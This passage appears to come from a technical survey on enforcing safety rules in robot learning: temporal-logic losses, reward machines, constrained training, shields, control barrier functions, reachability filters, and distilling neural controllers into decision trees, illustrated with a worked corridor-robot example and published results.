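A penalty can apply to a whole movement as well as a single moment. *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) converts rules written in linear temporal logic into a loss. This rule loss resembles the robustness value with its sign reversed, but it stops at zero once the robot obeys the rule, and it uses smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum to allow gradient-based training. The total error is the distance from a human demonstration plus a constant times the rule loss.

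The loss is zero once the rule is satisfied, so training does not encourage the controller to leave a margin. A robot that must always stay at least 0.35 m away gets the same loss at 0.36 m as at 2 m. An engineer who wants a margin has to write it into the rule.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tried the method on a PR-2, a two-armed research robot. A person steered the robot by remote control to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container, but found it hard to hold the cup steady and often tipped it too early. The researchers then added the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". In a second task, the robot had to reach for a red cube, and the added rules required it to avoid a bowl and visit a green cube on the way.

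| Task on the PR-2 | Rule loss, before → after | Distance from the demonstration, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 0.083 → 0.004 | 0.003 → 0.029 |
| Reaching | 0.114 → 0.010 | 0.006 → 0.071 |

The rule loss fell by more than 90% in both tasks but did not reach zero, so the planned movements still broke the rules slightly. In the pouring task, the network steadied the cup a little, but it also moved the cup close to the container earlier. That made the condition "far from the container" false, so the rule no longer restricted the tilt. This shortcut was harmless and arguably what the person wanted. But a rule against going fast when a person is near could similarly lead the corridor robot to swerve into a side corridor whenever it sees someone.

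The method worked least well on speed limits. In simulated drawing tasks with one demonstration each, training cut the loss for avoiding an obstacle from 0.0695 to 0.0003, but cut the loss for a speed limit only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. One likely reason is that the system had to match the demonstration's position at each moment, which left little room to slow down. A stopping rule would conflict with the demonstrations in the same way if the demonstrators drove too fast.

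When the researchers trained on a hundred demonstrations and tested on new starting positions, searching for bad cases during training helped most with the rule to stay between two boundaries, cutting the remaining loss from 0.0022 to 0.0002. It made almost no difference for the speed limit.

If the program that turns a formula into a loss had an error, the controller would be trained on the wrong rule. A University of Edinburgh project (2024) co-led by Ramamoorthy aims to generate this program from a machine-checked proof, so that the loss matches the formula. Training could still fail to bring the loss to zero.

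### Rewards and guided exploration

In reinforcement learning a rule can change what the robot earns. A reward machine is a state machine that reads predicates and pays out rewards as the task progresses:

```
TO_PICKUP -> CARRYING    when the robot has the parcel       reward  0
CARRYING  -> DELIVERED   when the recipient has the parcel   reward  1
any state -> same state  when moving with a person near      reward -0.1
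```

The controller receives the machine's current state as an extra input. It can then learn that reaching the recipient without a parcel earns no reward, which it couldn't learn from the position sensors alone. The designer can also give small rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up the parcel, so that the robot doesn't have to complete a whole delivery by chance before it learns anything.

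If a rule is expressed as a penalty in the reward, the controller will learn to break it whenever doing so increases the total reward. If waiting for someone to pass reduces the robot's reward by 0.2 through delayed deliveries, and creeping past them reduces it by 0.1, the best-scoring behaviour is to creep past. A penalty of 100 would remove that incentive, but a robot that moves at random early in training might then learn to stand still before it ever delivers a parcel.

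Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and use rules to suggest which actions to try. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both extend proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the controller.

When H-PPO-Product chooses actions during training, it multiplies the probability of each action that the rules recommend by 1 + λε, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. λ represents trust in the rules and is at most 1, while ε shrinks to zero as training goes on. If the corridor robot's network gives "stop" a probability of 0.2 and the rules recommend stopping, the strongest setting (λε = 1) raises it to 0.4/1.2 = 0.33, so the robot would still choose another action two times out of three.

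H-PPO-SymLoss changes the training loss rather than the choice of actions. It builds a reference controller that gives recommended actions a high probability and all others a low one. An extra loss term compares the network with this reference, and the weight of that term also falls to zero.

Murari and colleagues tested both in simulated games against plain PPO and a reward machine. They reused rules learned on easy versions of each task, without changing them, on harder versions. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find the key that matches a door, open the door and reach a goal. The rules were learned on an 8 × 8 grid with one key, and the hardest test was a 16 × 16 grid with four keys.

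| Game | What happened on the harder versions |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | With four keys, the reward machine never scored above zero. On the largest grid with four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible score |
| OfficeWorld (fetching and patrolling) | H-PPO-Product learned fastest at first, but H-PPO-SymLoss finished with the highest scores. In the coffee-and-mail task H-PPO-Product levelled off just above 0.65 |
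| WaterWorld (touching moving balls in order) | H-PPO-Product scored highest, close to 0.6 with two colour sequences. H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than plain PPO |

This pattern makes sense because when rewards are rare, the agent first has to find one, and changing its actions helps with that. A change to the loss can only reinforce good actions that the agent has already tried. The reward machine's failure is weaker evidence against reward machines in general, because the researchers built this one from the same partial rules and did not retune the learning settings for the harder tasks.

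Neither variant would be enough for a stopping rule, because by the end of training the rules have no influence and the network keeps only the behaviour that also earned reward. Letting the rules fade completely may not be best for performance either. In a further test, H-PPO-Product kept some of its bias towards the rules to the end, which tended to improve stability and scores on the hardest tasks. Both variants also choose from a short list of actions, and the researchers leave continuous commands, such as the corridor robot's speed, to future work.

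### Rules for large models

One way to build a rule into a language model is to check its output with a program and train the model on the results, since nobody can set a rule by hand among billions of weights. *SafeNet* (Wang, Fan and colleagues) did this with language models that write plans for simulated robots. One task was to stack blocks in an order that satisfied a formula in signal temporal logic. The other was to cross a grid to a goal within a time window while avoiding obstacles.

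Fine-tuning had two stages. Each model first trained on plans that a checking program had verified as correct. It then trained on pairs of plans for the same problem, ranked by the checker's scores, and learned to make the better plan more likely. Every test used 512 new problems. An "unsafe" plan broke some part of the formula, for example by causing a collision or missing a deadline. An "invalid" plan had the wrong format or an impossible move.

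| Task and model | Training | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Mistral-7B | None, rules in the prompt | 6 | 31 | 475 |
| Blocks, Mistral-7B | Correct plans | 454 | 56 | 2 |
| Blocks, Mistral-7B | Correct plans, then pairs | 469 | 29 | 14 |
| Small maps, Mistral-Small | None, rules in the prompt | 37 | 376 | 99 |
| Small maps, Mistral-Small | Correct plans, then pairs | 464 | 22 | 26 |
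| Large maps, Mistral-7B | Correct plans, then pairs | 286 | 188 | 38 |

In the block task, the share of safe plans rose from 1.2% to 91.6%, mostly because the model learned to produce valid plans. The number of unsafe plans hardly changed, but their share of valid plans fell from 84% to 6%. The safety improvement is clearer on small maps, where the number of unsafe plans fell from 376 to 22.

The result on large maps is more worrying, because 37% of the model's plans were unsafe even though its training maps included grids of that size with as many obstacles. Model size mattered too. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced safe plans for only 47% of the small maps after both stages. A checker already exists for this task, so a robot could run it on every plan and reject those that fail.

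Vision-language-action models take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements, so they may never write a plan that a program can read. Developers can instead let the model act in a simulator and count violations. Constrained training keeps this count separate from the reward. It seeks the highest average reward J_r for which the average number of violations J_c stays below a limit d, usually by adjusting a penalty weight λ during training:

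maximize J_r − λ(J_c − d), and raise λ while J_c > d

If the corridor robot is allowed one violation per thousand deliveries but commits fifty, λ rises until the penalty outweighs what the robot gains from a violation. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty. But the limit applies to an average, so a robot could meet it and still commit nearly all its violations at one blind corner. The limit also covers only violations that the simulator can produce and detect.

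Developers can also write the rules in the prompt, without changing the weights, as a list that some call a robot constitution. Rules are easiest to change here because a new sentence takes effect at once, and the list can include rules that are hard to express in a formula, such as "don't hand scissors to a toddler". This method is also the least direct, because whether the robot follows a rule depends on how the model interprets it and weighs it against the user's request.

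The *SafeNet* experiments included five untrained models with the rules in their prompts, which gives one measure of this method. On small maps, the best of the five followed the rules in 7% of cases. Wang and colleagues used small, compressed models and wrote the rules as formulas, so current large models given rules in plain English should do much better. Their failure rate would still need measuring for each robot and set of rules.

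### A habit that saves data

A network trained to follow a rule may still break it too often to be safe. Suppose the corridor robot's network follows its braking rule in 99.9% of decisions. At twenty decisions a second, it makes 1,200 decisions in a minute near people and breaks the rule about once. In practice the violations would probably cluster in a few unusual situations, such as meeting a person on crutches, where the robot might fail every time.

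Building in rules speeds up learning, which helps most when data are scarce, though the rules may limit a network's accuracy when data are plentiful. Towell and Shavlik trained networks to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that mark where genes begin. Their starting rules were so strict that they recognized none of the 53 promoters in the data. Yet a network built from these rules needed only about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of its best error rate, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. On their second DNA problem, the rule-based network needed about a third as many examples as the ordinary network, but the ordinary network was two percentage points more accurate with the largest training set.

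Silva and Gombolay found a similar benefit with rules from people who had no training in the task. Fifteen volunteers, mostly computer science students, each built a decision tree for two simulated drones that track wildfires, in a study that took about 45 minutes. The reward was the negative distance to the fires, so higher was better. Before training, the volunteers' trees had a median score of −23, better than the −52 that a randomly initialized network reached after training. With training, the volunteers' networks improved to −7.9.

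These reductions in training come from DNA data and simulated drones. They may be larger or smaller on a physical robot, where every training example takes time and wears the hardware. Rules can shorten training even if the network doesn't always follow them, so the corridor robot's designers could use them for that purpose and still rely on a separate filter to override the network when it fails to brake.

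## Enforcing rules while the robot runs

A safety filter is a small program between the network and the motors. The corridor robot's network outputs a speed, and the filter passes it on if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe command. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that computes the safety margin, a fallback controller such as "brake hard", and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback takes over.

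A filter that checks every command before it reaches the motors can guarantee that the robot follows a rule, which training cannot do. If the check is correct, the rule holds even when the network outputs random commands, so the engineer doesn't need to know anything about the network.

But the filter needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. To decide whether 1.0 m/s is safe, it needs figures for the robot's braking, the speed of people and the scanner's error. If the floor is wetter than the model assumes, the filter will approve commands it should block, so the robot also needs a monitor that compares its actual motion with the model's predictions.

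### Shields as games

When the model has a finite list of situations and actions, engineers usually call the filter a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a rule in linear temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. A program turns the rule into a state machine with an error state for violations, then combines it with the model to make a game in which the controller and the surroundings take turns. The surroundings may do anything the model allows, and the controller loses if the game reaches the error state.

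The program solves the game backwards. It marks the error state as lost, then keeps marking states from which the surroundings can force the game into a lost state, until it finds no more. While the robot runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to avoid the lost states.

Suppose the model divides the corridor into cells. The robot moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per turn and can change its speed by only one cell per turn, while a person may step one cell towards it. The robot loses if the gap closes while it is moving. If the robot moves two cells when five are free and the person steps forward, two free cells remain. The robot can slow only to one cell on the next turn, so another step by the person closes the gap. The shield therefore allows the higher speed only when at least six cells are free, whereas a check that looked one turn ahead would allow it with four.

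Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Opening the inlet valve can add up to 6 litres, because the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The program computed this shield from a game with 602 states in under a second. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

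The shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in the model. A vague model therefore makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. An incorrect model is worse, because the method counts any event outside the model as a win for the controller. For example, if someone runs at the corridor robot at two cells per turn, which the model rules out, the shield then allows every action. An engineer should instead make the robot brake whenever the model fails.

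### Shields for uncertain facts

The shield above needs to know whether a person is ahead, but a camera network can usually give only a probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) writes such facts into a logic program with their probabilities attached, for example 0.8 for an obstacle in front. The program then computes how likely each action is to be safe. The shield multiplies the network's probability for the action by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1:

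π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) · π(a|s) / Σ_b P(safe|s,b) · π(b|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s. If a person is ahead with probability 0.8, and driving on would then hit them, the corridor robot's two actions come out like this:

```
            network   safe   product   after rescaling
drive on     0.90     0.2     0.18          0.64
stop         0.10     1.0     0.10          0.36
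```

The chance of a collision falls from 72% to 51%, which is still far too high. This kind of shield makes unsafe actions less likely but doesn't forbid them unless the logic program gives them a safety probability of exactly zero. For a stopping rule, the designer could add a threshold that blocks any action with less than, say, a 99.9% chance of being safe.

The formula is more useful in training because it is differentiable, so the network can learn through it to propose "drive on" less often. Looking several steps ahead is possible but can be cumbersome to specify, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026).

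### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

Distance and speed vary continuously, and dividing them into cells wastes precision. A control barrier function works with the measured values directly. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or more when the rule holds and negative when it doesn't. For the rule "stay at least 0.35 m away", h = d − 0.35, where d is the distance to the person. The filter allows only commands for which

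dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and the designer chooses the constant γ. (The general form replaces γh with any suitable increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) The robot may lose margin quickly while the margin is large, but it may not lose any more once the margin reaches zero. If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

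While the person stands still, the margin shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.35). With γ = 2 per second and a measured distance of 0.60 m:

v ≤ 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.5 m/s

The filter therefore reduces a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s. At 0.45 m the cap is 0.2 m/s, and the robot keeps slowing as it approaches without reaching 0.35 m.

An arm has several joints to command at once, so the filter looks for the safe command u closest to the network's command u_net:

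minimize ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

For many robots, the condition is linear in the command, so the problem is a quadratic program. A computer can solve this standard type of optimization problem in well under a millisecond.

The robot's brakes limit how large γ can be. To follow the falling speed cap, the robot must decelerate at γv. At 1.0 m/s with γ = 2, that is 2 m/s², the most the corridor robot's brakes can deliver. With γ = 4, the filter would allow 1.0 m/s until the robot was 0.60 m from the person. The robot needs 0.35 m to stop from that speed, so it would end up 0.25 m from the person and break the rule.

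A moving person changes the result even more. If the person at 0.60 m is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away. It can drive forward only when the person is more than 1.15 m away.

Designers can also put the barrier condition inside the network. *BarrierNet* (2021) makes the quadratic program the network's last layer, so that every output satisfies the condition. Because the layer is differentiable, training can adjust how fast the margin may shrink in different situations. A robot with this layer could learn to approach a wall quickly and a person slowly. The layer still relies on the same model of the robot that an external filter would use.

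### Keeping a stop available

Another kind of filter checks whether the robot could still stop in time after carrying out the next command. It does this by computing reachable sets, which contain every state that the robot or a person could enter within a given time. The corridor robot sends a new command every 0.05 s. If it drives at 1.0 m/s for one more step and then stops, it covers 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40 m in 0.65 s. In that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.04 m. The filter therefore approves another step at full speed only if everyone is more than 1.44 m away. Otherwise the robot follows the stopping plan that the filter approved one step earlier.

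This gives a proof by induction that the robot always has a safe plan to fall back on. The robot starts at rest, which is safe, and each approved step comes with a complete plan for stopping. A person can still walk into the robot, but only after it has stopped.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied such a filter to a simulated six-joint arm beside a person. The network chose a new target five times a second, and the filter checked the motion 250 times a second. Each check took about 0.5 ms and used an assumed maximum speed of 2 m/s for any human joint. The filter reduced dangerous collisions from about 20% of episodes to none, and the arm reached its targets about 65% of the time with or without it. In about 10% of episodes, the filtered arm failed because the recorded human figure walked into it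 after it had stopped. In most of its other failures, the person blocked the way.

In a second task, where the shortest path went through the person, the filter also helped the network learn. The unfiltered network never learned to go around the person and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training. The filtered network learned to go around, probably because collisions no longer ended its episodes early. All the human motion came from one recording, with its start time and position varied, so the test of learning was narrow. The safety proof covers any human motion below 2 m/s, but it assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

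*Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) applies reachable sets to a quadcopter controller in which a symbolic planner computes distant waypoints and a trained neural network flies towards nearer subgoals. The reachability program checks the network's actions and also chooses subgoals that the network can reach safely. On a small embedded computer, in surroundings the network had not trained for, the system stayed safe, met its time limits and navigated at least 1.7 times faster than a state-of-the-art alternative.

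### Filters for large robot models

A vision-language-action model has no list of obstacle positions, so a filter for it needs its own way to locate obstacles. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter for a robot arm and called it AEGIS. A separate vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and the program encloses it in an ellipsoid. A barrier function then keeps a second ellipsoid, drawn around the gripper, from touching the first.

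Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system picks the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In 1,600 simulated episodes with the model π0.5, the share without any collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Collisions still happened in the other episodes, partly because the proof's conditions did not always hold. The system sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also protected only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could hit things.

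Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this type of filter on a physical arm with one obstacle in the direct path. None of the 240 filtered runs in familiar layouts had a collision, though the obstacles may have been easier to find than those in Hu and colleagues' cluttered scenes. But when the filter pushed the arm off its usual path, the arm ended up in situations that π0.5's training had not covered, and its task success rate fell to 5%.

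More varied training largely solved this problem. Huang and colleagues replaced 150 ordinary demonstrations with 150 in which the arm took different routes to the same goal, with no obstacles present. Success with the filter rose to 65% for putting a sponge in a basket and 75% for closing a drawer. With demonstrations of steering around obstacles, the rates were 75% and 90%. The filter was still needed. Without it, the model trained on varied routes avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and only half of those with unfamiliar ones.

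Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid the problem with a filter that slows or stops the arm without moving it off the network's chosen path. The filter uses the same stopping check as Thumm and Althoff. They also left speed out of the network's inputs, so that slowing the arm doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs. On a sorting task beside a person, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 43% for a barrier filter that pushed it sideways. Each check took 0.20 ms, compared with 0.64 ms for the barrier filter.

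| Filter and test | Safety, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff, simulated arm | Dangerous collisions in about 20% of episodes → none | About 65% → about 65% |
| Hu and colleagues, simulated arm | Runs without a collision 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, physical arm, π0.5 with ordinary training data | Runs without a collision 0% → 100% | Sponge 30% → 5%, drawer 45% → 5% |
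| Römer and colleagues, physical arm near people | Time steps in violation 56% → 0% | 79% → 80% |

Römer and colleagues count a violation whenever a harmful collision was possible, even if nobody was hit, so the 56% is less alarming than it looks. Braking along the path works well when a person is in the way, because people usually move on. A box left in the path would stop the arm indefinitely, so a filter that steers around obstacles would work better in that case.

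Filters can also act while the model is still generating a movement, as in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026). Averaged over eight object-handling scenarios from Hu and colleagues' benchmark, this method avoided collisions in 84% of runs, compared with 75% for AEGIS, but its runs took about 50% more steps.

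Humanoids are harder to filter because a sudden correction to an arm can upset the robot's balance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a whole-body barrier filter with a control loop that runs 2,000 times a second. Tests on a physical robot covered balancing on one leg, keeping both hands inside a set area during tai chi movements, and avoiding obstacles while a person steered it remotely.

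Some filters for humanoids get obstacle positions from a headset or assume they are known in advance. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) instead uses a camera on the robot and lets the operator exempt one object from the filter. Without this exemption, the filter would treat the switch as an obstacle and prevent the robot from touching it.

### When no safe action is left

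Suppose the corridor robot is driving at 1.0 m/s when someone steps out of a doorway and stands 0.60 m ahead. The barrier condition caps the speed at 0.5 m/s, but the brakes need 0.35 s, including their delay, to slow the robot to that speed. No command the robot can carry out satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution.

A common fix is to let the program violate the condition slightly, with a penalty for doing so. This always produces a command, but *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that it removes the guarantee. Changing γ at that moment doesn't help much. In an example from *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), doubling a similar constant restored a solution only temporarily. The designer had declared some states safe even though the robot could not recover from them, and the remedy is to remove those states from the safe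 set.

For the corridor robot, this means subtracting the stopping distance from the margin. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s then counts as safe only if it is at least 0.70 m from the person. To obey the rule when someone appears at 0.60 m, it would have to pass the doorway at about 0.8 m/s or less. If it is moving faster, no filter can prevent a violation after the person has appeared, so the model has to include the speed limit near doors.

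On a more complicated robot, it may be impossible to write down the full set of recoverable states. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes backup barrier functions, which build a smaller set while the robot runs. The filter simulates a backup controller, such as full braking, and accepts only states from which that controller brings the robot to safety. As long as the robot stays in this set, the backup controller's command is always valid.

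The software can also fail to find a safe command that exists. A general-purpose solver may run out of time without showing whether the problem is unsolvable or just needs more time. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact method for problems with a single safety condition and limits on each motor. The method tests whether a solution exists. If one does, and the network's own command is within the motors' limits, the method finds the solution in at most as many passes as there are motors.

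### Jerky switching

A filter that can only pass the network's command or brake hard may alternate between the two. With such a filter, the corridor robot would drive when the person is 1.45 m away, brake at 1.43 m, and lurch forward again when the person steps back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists worn motors and uncomfortable passengers among the consequences. One remedy is to wait for extra clearance before handing control back to the network, as the corridor robot's state machine does. Another is to blend the two commands near the boundary. A barrier filter also makes smaller corrections because it computes the safe command nearest to the network's.

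*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) also reduces the switching, by predicting more steps so that the filter can begin with a gentle correction. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) checks the network's whole next movement before it starts. If the movement would trigger an emergency stop partway through, the method replaces it with a random safe movement or shortens it to end before the conflict. In a simulated task beside a person, emergency stops fell from 2.5% of the network's steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, but shortening reduced it slightly.

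### Overcaution

A filter that assumes worst-case behavior from everyone may stop the robot for a person who is standing still and talking on the phone. For robot arms, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) relaxes the rule to permit contact if the arm's energy is below a limit for the body part concerned. The limit is lower where the person could be trapped against something. In impact tests with a pendulum, the measured energy stayed below the limits.

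Learned filters can be overcautious for a different reason. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also from lifting the bag. Its margin came from a classifier that labelled situations as safe or failed, with almost nothing in between, so the filter could not compare actions until the last moment. The remedy is to train a margin that changes gradually.

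Engineers can check whether a filter interferes too much by running it on a controller that already behaves well. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested the same filter on a strong and a weak controller for handling a bag of sweets. The filter did not override the strong controller unnecessarily.

Even a filter with an accurate margin can leave the robot stuck. If the network keeps outputting commands that would drive the robot through a box, the closest safe command may be to stop in front of it. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the barrier condition but adds a preference for safe commands that make progress along a route around the obstacle.

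### Networks that lean on the filter

If the filter is active during training, the network may never learn to act safely without it. Suppose the corridor robot's network proposes 1.0 m/s towards a person, the filter stops the robot, and the training program gives the proposal the reward for stopping. Training then does nothing to discourage the unsafe proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and require the shield to stay on after training. They also let the designer punish the unsafe proposal, but the network may still make it.

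The size of the penalty matters, as with other penalties in the reward. In one of Thumm and colleagues' simulated tasks, a penalty of 0.01 for each intervention made no difference. At 0.1, the network avoided triggering the filter so strongly that it performed much worse at the task. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) removes the need for a penalty by alternating training steps that improve the task with steps that improve safety. This can make the unfiltered network safer, which matters if the filter fails.

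Other researchers see less of a problem as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained and run with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that such a network learns to avoid needless overrides because they slow it down. Both results depend on keeping the filter unchanged. If people complain that the corridor robot stops too often and an engineer loosens its filter, the robot may start driving closer to them, so the engineer should retrain and test the network with the new filter.

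## Extracting decision trees and formulas from a trained controller

A safety filter can keep a robot within its rules even if no one knows how the network chooses its commands. An engineer who wants to check or correct those choices needs a readable description of how the network makes them. The usual way to get one is distillation, which trains a simpler model (the student) to imitate the network (the teacher).

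### Fitting a tree to recorded decisions

For the corridor robot, the engineer runs the network in a simulator and records the sensor readings and the command at every step. A tree-building program then looks for the test that best separates the commands, splits the records into two groups, and repeats the search within each group. The most common program, CART, dates from 1984. It can measure how mixed a group is with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp_k², where p_k is the share of records with command k. Suppose the network chose "drive" in 60 of 100 recorded situations and "stop" in the other 40:

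```
                         drive   stop   impurity
all 100 situations         60      40     0.480
distance below 1.5 m        2      38     0.095
distance 1.5 m or more     58       2     0.064
```

The test "distance below 1.5 m" produces two nearly pure groups, so CART would probably choose it. The engineer limits the depth of the tree or the number of endpoints, because otherwise CART may keep splitting until it has a separate endpoint for every oddity in the records.

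The tree also has to work in closed loop, where simple copying fails. If the network always slows down early for people, the records show high speeds only in a clear corridor, so CART may learn the test "if the speed is above 0.8 m/s, drive on". That test fits the records perfectly, but if the tree once brakes a moment late, the robot is moving fast near a person and the test keeps it driving.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast such errors can grow. If a student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the situations the teacher encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps. Ten seconds of driving at twenty decisions a second is 200 steps, so ε = 0.001 allows up to 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if each error had no effect on later ones. This is a worst case,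 but some problems reach it.

### Letting the student drive

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects situations that the student itself gets into:

```
record the teacher driving, with its command at each step
repeat:
    fit a tree to all the records so far
    let the tree drive, and record the situations it reaches
    ask the teacher for its command in each of them
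    add these situations and commands to the records
keep the tree that drives best in tests
```

In the second round, the corridor robot's tree brakes late, which adds a record of the robot moving fast close to a person, labeled with the teacher's command to stop. The next tree can no longer rely on speed alone. This loop suits distillation because a network can label thousands of situations in seconds, while a human demonstrator would soon tire of labeling. The labels may be poor, though, if the student reaches situations that the teacher's training did not cover.

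*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found, across roughly 40,000 distilled controllers, that DAgger produced better students than plain copying on simple control tasks and simulated robots. An easier way to also record recoveries is to add random noise to the teacher's commands and record how the teacher corrects the resulting errors. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) did this for a simulated cart balancing a pole, and the resulting tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs.

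DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. The student's extra penalty over a run is at most about uTε, where ε is now the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover from a late brake within a few steps, u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action causes a crash that ends the run, as it can for a robot that must stop for people, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

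### VIPER: weighting the decisions that matter

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example of how counting mistakes can mislead. A row of squares has a large reward just off the row near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns off the row to collect the large reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects nearly the full reward.

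Their method, VIPER, therefore uses the teacher's estimates of what each action is worth. Many reinforcement learning methods train such an estimate, Q(s,a), which is the total future reward if the controller takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it draws a new sample from the records, choosing each situation in proportion to

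weight(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

that is, the best action's value minus the worst's. For the corridor robot, two situations might look like this:

```
                          drive on    stop    weight
empty corridor              10         9.5      0.5
person 1.2 m ahead           0        10       10
```

Stopping in an empty corridor only delays a parcel, but driving on towards the person would be disastrous. The situation with the person therefore appears 20 times as often in the sample, which makes CART much more likely to add a test for it. After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best in validation.

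The weight is a cautious estimate because it assumes that a mistaken tree would choose the worst action. If braking hard is worth 10, braking gently 9.9 and accelerating 0, the situation gets a weight of 10, even though confusing the two kinds of braking loses only 0.1. The weights also depend on the reward. If the designer set only a small penalty for passing close to people, the values would hardly differ and VIPER would give close passes little weight. For teachers without a value estimate, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. This measures how strongly the network prefers one action, which may have little to do with how much reward a mistake would lose.

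Bastani and colleagues measured the size of their trees because they wanted them small enough for a solver to prove properties about them. Their main test was the Atari game Pong. The teacher took screen images as input, while the tree took seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. They ran 80 rounds with ten recorded games each.

| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with plain DAgger |
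|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A node is either a test or an endpoint, so the 769-node tree has 384 tests. A tree one-sixth the size already scores 20, so most of those tests add only the last point.

Later evidence on the weighting is mixed. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found that weighted and unweighted trees of equal size played Pong about equally well. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their teacher's value estimates may have been poor, or that the advantage disappears when the tree uses richer tests or when its number of endpoints is limited instead of its depth. In the larger 2025 comparison, the weighted version did best on Atari games. The weighting takes little extra work when good value estimates exist, so it is still a sensible default for a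 robot with a few critical decisions.

### How large the trees get

The trees are tiny on the simplest tasks. Bastani and colleagues' tree needed only one test to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. But their tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. It earned a reward of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189.

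In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited every tree to 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes in total.

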